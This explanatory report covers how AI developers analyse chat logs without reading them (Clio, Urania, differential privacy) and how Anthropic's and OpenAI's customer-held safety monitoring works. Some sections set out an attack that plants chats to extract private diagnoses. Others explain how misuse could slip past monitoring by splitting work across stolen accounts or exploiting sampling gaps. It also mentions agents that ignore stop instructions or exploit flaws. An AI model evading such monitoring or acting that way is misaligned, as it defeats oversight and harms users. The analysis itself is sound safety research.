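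State law would usually determine how long an American hospital keeps the patient's record. If the developer had signed a business associate agreement, HIPAA would let the hospital share the prompt with it to find out what went wrong in the service. One death would be far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, so California would normally not require the developer to report it.

In both places, the hospital can preserve the evidence more easily than anyone else. It already controls the patient's record and is allowed to read it, so it could store each prompt and answer with the summary for as long as a complaint is likely. It would have to protect another copy of sensitive data, but it could then show the developer exactly what the model had received.

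## Analysing conversations without reading them

A developer whose staff aren't allowed to read conversations can still use software to analyse them and report aggregate results. Anthropic does this with Clio, which it described in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. OpenAI and Google have published studies that used similar methods. The companies built these tools mainly to find out what people use their models for, which is much easier than checking whether the models' answers were right.

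### From a sample to a list of clusters

Clio begins with a random sample of conversations. It can pick whole conversations, which gives long and short ones the same chance of selection, or pick single answers and then fetch the conversations they came from, which favours long ones. The choice could matter to someone looking for mistakes, because correcting the model several times makes a conversation longer. An analyst can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections to find conversations about politics.

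A small model then reads each conversation and answers questions that the analyst wrote in advance, which Anthropic calls facets. One facet might be what the user wanted, and another might be how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. For open-ended questions, the model writes a summary of at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. The later steps use these summaries instead of the conversations.

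Next, Clio converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k clusters, of which there can be thousands. It places k centres among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret, because someone who controls many accounts could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice.

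Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger model then reads 50 summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description. Another model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1, which could single out one person, to 5, which identifies nobody. A description needs at least a 3 to pass, which means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to narrow ones.

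Anthropic estimated in 2024 that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and only a few authorised staff can see the results.

### The tests of 2024

Anthropic staff compared 200 conversations with their Clio summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out. In an average cluster, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong. Anthropic has long since replaced the models it used in these tests, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

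To test the whole system, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful topics, Clio got 84% right. Anthropic attributed part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write about such topics, which made those test conversations worse.

To test privacy, Anthropic ran its automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. It had scored 98% on a separate test of 1,237 descriptions, roughly half of which contained private details Anthropic had invented.

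Clio also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and Anthropic compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and Anthropic investigated why they disagreed in some clusters.

Some false alarms were on job applications, perhaps because the personal details in a CV make it resemble an attempt to track someone. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. They also missed many violations, flagging only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster of requests for an extremely violent and sexual novel.

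Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as correct in this comparison, but their correlation with staff ratings was 0.84 on a sample of 200 conversations, so some of the apparent classifier errors may have been Claude's. The method still worked because Anthropic had two separate judgements of each conversation and could look for clusters where they differed. But it usually has no judgement of an ordinary answer about a medicine.

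### The pilot with outside researchers

Three outside groups designed the studies in Anthropic's 2026 pilot: a Stanford lab that works on language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May, all from Free, Pro and Max plans, with no business or API use.

The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and gave the researchers only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, dangerous information, company secrets and accuracy, but it could not suppress a finding for being embarrassing.

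Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports the early results. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. The Oxford group found that people pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, and seemed satisfied where it simply helped. Neither result gives an error rate, and a satisfied user may still have received a wrong answer. The Stanford result suggests, though, that errors in consumer chats could have serious consequences.

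Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description. They redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. These clusters accounted for between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but held back those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions, because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions.

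Anthropic then gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and identified none. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source tool, because the cluster's description repeated phrases from the tool's own text. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the tool, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

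### Forced answers and harsh descriptions

Clio's reports can mislead when a question requires the model to find something in every conversation, because it will do so even if a conversation contains nothing relevant. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a question about users' attitudes to running. Someone who asks for book recommendations might end up in a cluster of people who dislike running, because the model infers that they would rather sit down.

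The same thing happens when an analyst asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't offer "nothing" as an answer. Claude then criticises every conversation, even those in which it behaved well, which makes failures look common.

The cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they were. Claude writes them under instructions that encourage it to describe harmful behaviour plainly, and it is already inclined to name a problem. It may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Someone searching for wrong answers could therefore find a cluster that is described as failures but is full of correct answers.

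Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, because the model words its summaries differently each time. Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. It also merges some clusters that are too small to publish alone. If complaints about medical advice seem to double between two runs, Clio may have divided the conversations differently.

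Analysts can avoid some of these errors by adding a "nothing notable" option and using fixed categories when they want to count something. But Anthropic concedes that mistakes caused by badly worded questions are hard to catch, because nobody can read the conversations to check. It had its partners first try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real data.

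### How a rare failure disappears

Suppose that Claude recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in one conversation in 100,000. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the expected number of cases is

250,000 × 1/100,000 = 2.5.

The sample has about a 92% chance of containing at least one case. But if a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, no analyst will see a cluster about this failure. (Fifty is an illustration, though *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of image requests, used the same minimum.) For the expected number of cases in 250,000 conversations to reach 50, the failure would have to occur in 1 in 5,000 conversations, which is 20 times as often.

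Even a rate of 1 in 5,000 is barely enough, because the number of cases varies by chance between samples and would fall below 50 nearly half the time. At 1 in 4,000, it would reach 50 in about 95% of samples.

This calculation also assumes that all the cases land in the same cluster. If the analyst asked only what users wanted, the cases would be split between clusters. A wrong answer about paracetamol would be grouped with correct ones in a cluster with a name like "answer questions about painkiller doses", and the description wouldn't show that any of the answers were wrong.

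A bigger sample would help. Five million conversations should contain 50 cases of the one-in-100,000 failure, and analysing them at the 2024 price would cost about $2,440, which is not much for a company of Anthropic's size. But if the minimum were raised to 500, a failure would have to occur in at least 1 in 500 conversations to show up in a study the size of the pilot. Anthropic's response to the Imperial College audit may be good for privacy, but it will make rare failures harder to find.

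The Clio paper acknowledged this limit, warning that the tool is not useful for rare patterns, however serious. Anthropic also tells users that Clio's insights are never about the behaviour of a specific individual or customer, so an analyst couldn't use it to investigate a single complaint, such as one family's report of a bad dose.

### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT sorted chats using fixed lists of categories instead of relying on a model to invent them. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes the study's design. A tool called Privacy Filter first removed personal details from the chats. Five classifiers then labelled each chat from these lists, the longest of which had 333 entries, and OpenAI published only results aggregated across 100 users. Google's ATLAS, a study of 15 million interactions, also removed personal details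 and assigned chats to categories.

Fixed labels are better for counting because the categories stay the same from month to month. If the share of chats about health rises, the analyst knows the rise wasn't caused by a change in the category. Fixed labels are also less likely to reveal private details, because a label such as "health" can't contain anybody's name.

Clio is better for finding things nobody expected, because a list of labels written before a new product comes out may have no label for the way it fails. A developer could use Clio to find a possible problem and then train a classifier to count it. Anthropic similarly advises its research partners to use fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to understand what each category contains.

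### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Clio and OpenAI's study both lack. It requires a published result to be almost equally likely whether or not any particular conversation was in the data, so nobody can learn much about that conversation from the result.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that are the same except that one of them contains a single extra conversation. Let M be the analysis, which includes some random noise, and let E be any set of results it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such x, x′ and E,

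Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. Suppose ε is 0.04 and δ is zero. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, a result with a 10% chance of appearing without one user's conversation could have at most a 10.4% chance with it. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148, and the formula barely limits that chance. Actual leaks may be far smaller than this worst case.

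The guarantee requires noise, which affects small numbers most. One common method adds random noise, averaging 1/ε in size, to each count. If an analyst used a whole privacy budget of ε = 0.04 on one count, the result would be off by 25 on average. This would hardly matter for a count of 50,000 but would make a count of 50 nearly useless.

Google's Urania applies this idea to a process like Clio's. *Urania* describes the following steps:

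1. A model summarises each conversation, and the system converts the summaries into numbers, as Clio does.
2. A differentially private version of k-means places the cluster centres.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that then fall below a minimum.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
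6. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the description never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so an instruction hidden in a chat can't reach it.

Urania's privacy guarantee makes its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public collection of chats, then measured how many of Clio's topics Urania also found. Urania found 72% of them with weak privacy and 8% with the strongest setting they tried. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. Even the strongest setting has a total ε of about 5, so these losses occurred without an especially strict guarantee.

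The first small increase in privacy removed only 11% of the clusters but cut the share of topics found from 72% to 46%, which is the most worrying result for anyone looking for errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that the system was leaving out certain types of conversation, but they could not tell which. Unusual failures seem likely to be among them. The keyword list is another obstacle, because a description can't include a missed drug interaction if none of the 200 keywords comes close to it.

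Urania did better when a Gemini model compared its descriptions with those of the non-private version. The model chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, perhaps because they were shorter and more focused. But when it scored the descriptions separately for how well they summarised the original conversations, both versions averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the comparison is weak evidence that Urania's descriptions were good.

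Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so a person who discusses the same illness in 30 chats gets less protection than someone who mentions it in only one.

*SHIP* (2026) compares five approaches that offer differential privacy. Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. Tucker-Ray and colleagues applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images, and reported roughly 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, a far stricter privacy guarantee than in the original tests. A large sample makes this easier because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations.

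| | Anthropic's 2026 pilot | OpenAI's ChatGPT study | Google's image study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | About 250,000 per study | ChatGPT chats | 2.1 million |
| What the analyst gets | Written descriptions of clusters, and counts | Counts for fixed labels | Descriptions built from keywords, and shares of yes-or-no answers |
| Smallest group reported | A minimum number of accounts and conversations, which Anthropic plans to raise | 100 users | 50 conversations |
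| Mathematical privacy guarantee | None | None | Differential privacy, ε of at most 0.04 |

### An attack on a copy of Clio

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether Clio's layers of protection could withstand a deliberate attack. They built their own copy of the system, filled it mostly with public chats, and added invented medical chats that each described a person's age, sex, symptoms and disease. They then tried to recover the disease from Clio's published descriptions. The attacker knew the person's age, sex and at least one symptom, and could add chats to influence the descriptions.

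With 1,000 public chats and Claude models running Clio, a simple version of the attack identified the right disease for 34% of the targets, compared with 22% for an informed guess from age, sex and symptom alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when it found the disease in Clio's output, gave an answer for 17% of the targets and was right every time. The attack worked better on copies of Clio that ran on some other companies' models.

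Larger samples gave much more protection. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's pilot studies used even larger samples. Even a 2% success rate would be a serious leak if the targets were real patients.

Across the different models, the attack extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and the automated privacy auditor rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them its top rating, on the grounds that they contained no names or addresses. The auditor may have been applying its scale correctly, since thousands of people could fit a description of a 47-year-old man with a certain disease. But a neighbour who already knows that the man is ill and that he uses Claude could learn from it which disease he has.

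Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It considers the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. An attacker wouldn't know in advance when Anthropic would take a sample or what the researchers would ask, and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from a huge amount of traffic and then pass human review.

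Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand, and that criminals already send Claude very large numbers of automated messages. They also object, correctly, that the Imperial College audit didn't test this kind of attack. The audit looked only at finished results, so it provides little evidence of what someone could achieve by planting chats. Anthropic still has the better argument about the pilot, because the success rate fell steeply as the sample grew. Its case will weaken if it gives many more researchers access.

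The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines wrote in *Research highlight* that he was mildly surprised Anthropic hadn't used a provable guarantee, but that Clio's several layers sounded relatively reasonable. Urania resisted the attack better, even with privacy settings much weaker than anyone would normally use. When the attacker thought it had found a disease, it was right 48% of the time against the version of Urania that ran on Claude, compared with 100% against Clio. This was partly because Urania's noise sometimes adds a disease to the description of a cluster in which nobody mentioned it. These false entries protect patients, but they could also lead a developer to look for a problem that doesn't exist.

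Publishing clusters is still much safer than publishing transcripts. Anthropic released 1,250 interviews after removing identifying details, but Northeastern University reported that its researcher Tianshi Li used an ordinary language model to identify some of the people in them.

### Topics of use and correct answers

Clio's accuracy figures measure how well it sorts conversations by topic. Anthropic warns that it did not validate questions in which Claude judges a model's behaviour, and that nobody should cite the published figures to support those results. A system that sorts 94% of conversations into the right topic may be much worse at identifying false answers.

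Some errors are visible in the conversation itself. A second model can check a summary against its source, and if code fails, the user may paste in the error message. But a model can detect a wrong drug dose only if it has the correct one to compare, and a Claude model checking another Claude model's answer may have the same misunderstanding that caused the mistake. A newer model with access to a medical reference would be a better judge, though it still wouldn't have information about what happened to the patient.

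Users' reactions are another clue. Tucker-Ray and colleagues had Gemini answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, including whether the user discarded an image and tried again with nearly the same request. They also counted requests to correct factual errors in an image. A developer could use similar questions to find the subjects in which people most often correct a chatbot. This would suggest which subjects to check but wouldn't measure the error rate, because some users would only be changing their minds and others would accept a wrong answer without noticing.

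To get an error rate, the developer would have to correct for the mistakes of whatever model does the judging. Let p be the true share of conversations that contain an error, s the share of those errors that the judge catches, and f the share of correct conversations that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total, q, is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

A judge that catches 90% of errors might wrongly flag 1% of correct conversations in tests but 1.1% in real traffic. A developer who doesn't know about the difference would use 1% in the formula. If 5% of conversations contain an error, the estimate would be 5.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 1 in 5,000 does, the estimate would be more than six times too high.

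These tools could therefore give a useful estimate of how often common errors occur, provided the developer has tested the judge on conversations similar to the real ones. For rare errors, almost everything the judge flags would be a false alarm, and analysts who can't read the conversations couldn't pick out the real cases.

METR's study shows one way to test a judge. METR asked Claude to estimate how long each coding task would have taken without AI, then checked the estimates against the times developers had actually taken in an earlier study, and found that the two were correlated. An AI developer could do something similar for medical questions by having doctors mark a few thousand answers that patients had agreed to share, and measuring how often the judge agreed with the doctors.

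Anthropic took METR's sample from a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare conversations before and after the release. The same design could help find errors even with an imperfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags answers at the same rate in both periods, these false alarms largely cancel out in the comparison. A sudden rise in flagged answers about medicines would then be a good reason to test the new model on medicines, even if the exact number of wrong answers were unknown.

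## Safety monitoring when the customer holds the data

Clio works only on conversations that Anthropic has stored. A bank with a zero-retention agreement leaves it almost nothing to analyse, yet banks are among the customers that most want the strongest models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both developed customer-held monitoring, in which automated systems scan for misuse in content that is kept in the customer's own storage or encrypted with the customer's keys.

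### Misuse that one request doesn't show

Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), a real-time classifier checks each exchange separately, and the content is normally not kept afterward. This can stop a person who asks outright for malicious code, but it does little against someone who splits the work across conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or security tools in another. A student or a system administrator might ask either question.

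A simple calculation shows how much it helps to remember earlier requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as anyone else to send a certain kind of ambiguous request. One such request raises the chance that the sender is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is no reason to block anybody. If ten of them each counted as separate evidence, the odds would rise by a factor of

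3^10 = 59,049,

and the chance would be about 86%. Real requests aren't independent in this way. A professional security tester may send dozens of ambiguous requests for one legitimate reason, so a system that merely counted them would accuse a lot of testers.

A developer could do this sum with classifier scores alone, and Anthropic keeps those scores even under an ordinary ZDR agreement. But a score doesn't show whether two questions were about the same company, or whether the second built on the answer to the first. And if the developer later discovers a new kind of attack, it can't check earlier content for it, because that content no longer exists.

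Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He thought the developers disagreed mainly about how much raw content they needed besides such signals.

Agents make the problem worse because they can work for a long time and share tasks. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented against about 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated parts of the attack to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. If it carries on after a user tells it to stop, a check limited to a later request may miss the instruction.

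Someone using a stolen password or access key may send requests that are harmless in themselves but unusual for that account. A monitoring system can detect this only if it has data on how the account is normally used.

### The 30-day rule and its partial reversal

Anthropic's first Covered Models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model with extra safeguards, was open to everyone. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all prompts and outputs for both models to be stored for 30 days. This changed little for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

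A company with ZDR had to switch on storage wherever it wanted to use the new models, but could keep ZDR for older ones. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* said the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. That is a fair warning for anyone who assumed such an agreement would cover each new model.

Customers objected, partly for practical reasons. According to Anthropic, a company that lets another supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many of those who objected also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own trained staff to review anything suspicious.

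*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, because running its verified tests on the model would have meant exposing its private test questions. The data retention rule gave Anthropic more data to examine, but it also prevented an independent measurement of what the model could do.

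In an August risk report, which the DeepLearning.AI article quotes, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company might lose business if its competitors had no such requirement.

OpenAI didn't introduce one. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it described as a way to keep offering ZDR on its frontier models. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside Claude Fable 5.1. Competition probably contributed to the change, since Anthropic had named it as a worry. But Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, which it could hardly have done in the 13 days after OpenAI's preview.

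EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR in the meantime, and later added Fable 5.2. Some large companies could therefore use Anthropic's most capable public models without the stored history that Anthropic had said was necessary to detect the most sophisticated misuse.

Anthropic reduced the risk by limiting the arrangement mainly to customers' internal business applications, keeping its real-time classifiers running and reserving the right to withdraw the exemption after misuse. Still, the arrangement suggests that Anthropic saw the 30-day history as one of several layers of protection, which it could do without for a while if it trusted the customer.

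By December, both systems had reached customers, though neither was available everywhere:

- OpenAI began a phased rollout of PSP to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consulting firm.
- Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS in late November, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and other journalists reported. It covered Anthropic's own developer platform, the version of that platform on Amazon Web Services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft Foundry was still to come.
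- The 30-day rule remained the default for Covered Models, and Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November.

The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can now keep it in their own cloud accounts. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

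### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's main version is called ZDR with Private Safety Processing. To use it, a customer must set up storage that it controls and meet further technical requirements. Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, together with OpenAI's August announcement, gives the following sequence:

1. Classifiers check each exchange as it happens, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
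2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further examination, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer.
3. The system writes this record to the customer's storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. It expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it earlier.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is, but no copy of it.
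5. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and look for patterns.
6. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

Because of the second step, PSP keeps records of only some exchanges. Suppose the policy sampled one exchange in ten and the classifiers referred none. An attack of five innocent-looking requests would leave two or more records only about 8% of the time, while an attack of 100 requests would almost certainly leave several. PSP should therefore be much better at catching long attacks than short ones, unless the classifiers refer anything slightly suspicious, which would mean storing more.

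The customer can also add its own encryption key. OpenAI's key alone then can't decrypt the record, so the customer presumably has to grant access before any software can read it. Without its own key, the customer depends more on its control of the storage and on OpenAI's promise that staff won't see the content.

OpenAI uses the alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against an account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and, if it appeals, choose to share relevant content with OpenAI. This protects confidentiality but can make it hard for some customers to contest an alert. For example, a law firm defending an accused hacker might trigger a high-severity alert for cyber misuse with a proper brief. OpenAI's staff would see only the category and severity, and the firm might need its client's permission to show them why the alert was wrong.

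In August, Gogia described this as the customer holding the case and the developer the alert. He added that it moves investigative work to the customer without reducing it. This arrangement may suit a bank with a large security department better than a small company.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is for business and API customers. It isn't available to consumer ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

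### Private Retention on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI has another arrangement with a similar name, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off. Under this arrangement, OpenAI stores the encrypted content on its own infrastructure, and its staff have no access to it unless the law requires a review.

OpenAI can require Private Retention even for a customer who has ZDR. It reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers if it notifies them in writing first, and it would then keep some of their content from that model. OpenAI must have a reason connected with severe risk to require Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged content, but its terms set no such condition for Private Retention.

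OpenAI keeps flagged content and a sample of other requests, at least for its main text services. Private Retention also covers fewer services than ZDR. For example, a hospital can use OpenAI's audio service to transcribe recorded consultations under ZDR, but not under Private Retention.

It is less clear who holds the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer would control and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of. Its developer documentation in November described the Private Retention logs as encrypted but didn't mention customers' keys, and referred readers to an appendix of its technical white paper for details. Encryption gives a customer little protection from a company that holds the only key, so customers that care who holds the keys should get the answer in writing.

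### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

With Anthropic's system, EFS, a customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider charges for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. The customer sets the access rules and keeps an audit log. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy once the data has reached the customer's storage.

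Anthropic seems to want a fuller record than OpenAI. Its automated systems analyse a "rolling window of traffic", with no mention of sampling. The DeepLearning.AI article reported that the 30-day requirement would still apply, while The Stack reported that customers could use their own retention policies. Both reports can be true if customers set their own retention periods, with a minimum of 30 days.

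The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or receive it in its existing security alert software. A team member can then look up the original exchange and decide whether the alarm was justified.

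This arrangement works well for detecting the use of stolen credentials. If a bank employee's account sends hundreds of requests at night, the bank can find out within minutes whether she was working late or on holiday, but Anthropic can't. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, welcomed this division of labour in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, but he isn't a neutral judge because his bank helped design the arrangement.

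Sending alerts to the customer works less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic can limit this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, since a criminal gang would struggle to pose as a large bank. It is harder to rule out a dishonest administrator inside a real company. OpenAI has an advantage here because it receives the category and severity of each alert, whatever the customer does about it.

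Customers should also check which parts of EFS they have switched on. In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. If a company chose customer-owned storage without fully automated review, Anthropic's reviewers might still open some of its logs. Pogorelec writes that in the beta, staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the content, and mentions no such exception.

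On Bedrock and on Google's own service, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves that company's environment. Amazon and Google hold the stored data under the standard rule too, so on these services EFS adds customer control over the storage.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | All prompts and answers | Prompts and answers, apparently all of them | Exchanges that a classifier refers, and a sample | Flagged content and a sample |
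| Where | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their own services | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account | OpenAI |
| Can the customer use its own keys? | Yes, if eligible | Yes | Yes | Previewed in August; not mentioned in the November documentation |
| Can the developer's staff read it? | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag | No, with fully automated review | Only if the customer shares it | Only if the law requires it |
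| Who gets the alert? | Anthropic, where it stores the data itself | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | OpenAI gets category and severity |

### Attacks on several customers at once

Anthropic originally argued that storage was needed because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Monitoring customer-held data can connect one customer's accounts, but connecting accounts across customers is much harder because each customer's content is stored separately.

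If a group stole access keys from three companies and used each for a third of an attack, each company's monitoring would cover only the third that used its key. If all three companies had stored their content with Anthropic, software could have compared the requests and perhaps detected that they used the same phrases or named the same target.

If an attacker divides an attack among three companies, OpenAI could still detect some of it from the alerts it receives. Three alerts of the same category on one night, one from each company, would be a reason to contact all three, but the attacker divides the attack to avoid triggering alerts. A developer could also compare coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, which would reveal exact copies but might miss reworded ones.

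How much this matters depends on how many attackers use large companies' accounts. Anyone who can open an ordinary account has less need to steal one from a large company, and Anthropic can still store and compare what people send through ordinary accounts. But a stolen company account would appeal to a careful attacker because Anthropic can't read its history.

### Staff who can't read and software that can

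CX Today quotes Anthropic's announcement as promising customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the claim more cautiously, as protection equivalent to zero data retention.

The claim holds up reasonably well if privacy means that no Anthropic employee reads the content. In one respect, EFS is more private than Anthropic's ordinary ZDR agreement, under which the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years. But the DeepLearning.AI article points out that a company's systems may be able to see data that its staff can't. Software has to decrypt a prompt to examine it, wherever the prompt is stored. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said the monitoring is done by "automated systems we provide to you".

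Customers therefore have to trust the software's search criteria as well as the people who run it. An audit log can show that a program opened a record, but not what the program was searching for. If a developer widened the search from cyberattacks to anything that might embarrass the company, a customer might not notice until strange alerts arrived, and might never notice if the program sent them elsewhere. There is no evidence that either company has done this, but as of September neither had published its exact criteria for an alert or an independent audit of the software's design.

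An alert also reveals some information even when it quotes nothing from the conversation. If OpenAI received a series of biological-risk alerts from a drug company that had never worked with viruses, it might guess that the company had started to. A transcript would reveal far more.

EFS also differs from ordinary ZDR in that the content still exists. A bank that previously stored nothing after each request now holds up to a month of its employees' exchanges, which it must protect from theft and may have to hand over to a court. This changes little for the many companies that already keep such logs for their own purposes, but EFS is very different from ZDR for companies that wanted no record anywhere.

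*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, proposes two technical ways to make such software easier to trust, which could support safety checks without routine human access. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a machine, so that even the machine's operators can't read the data inside. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. The hardware signs a statement about the software it has started, and the outsider compares this with what they expected.

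jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, explain how this works in a private journal app. Before the app sends any text to the company's cloud machine, it asks for signed evidence from the machine's processor and graphics chip. It checks the signatures against those of the chipmakers, AMD and NVIDIA, and compares the software with values built into the app's open-source code. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The company can't quietly change what the app accepts, because it would have to publish a new version for everyone to see.

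A bank could in principle make the same kind of check before it lets a monitoring program use its key. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's mentioned either technique, so customers shouldn't assume they have this protection.

Attestation would only confirm to a bank that the program was the one it had approved. The bank would have to inspect the program first to know what it did with the data. Developers might show the code only to a few auditors, because attackers would study the detection rules if they spread. Every update would also need a new check, even when the developer wanted to respond to a new attack within hours. Tetali lists software updates among the open challenges, along with appeals and incidents.

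### What the developer learns about wrong answers

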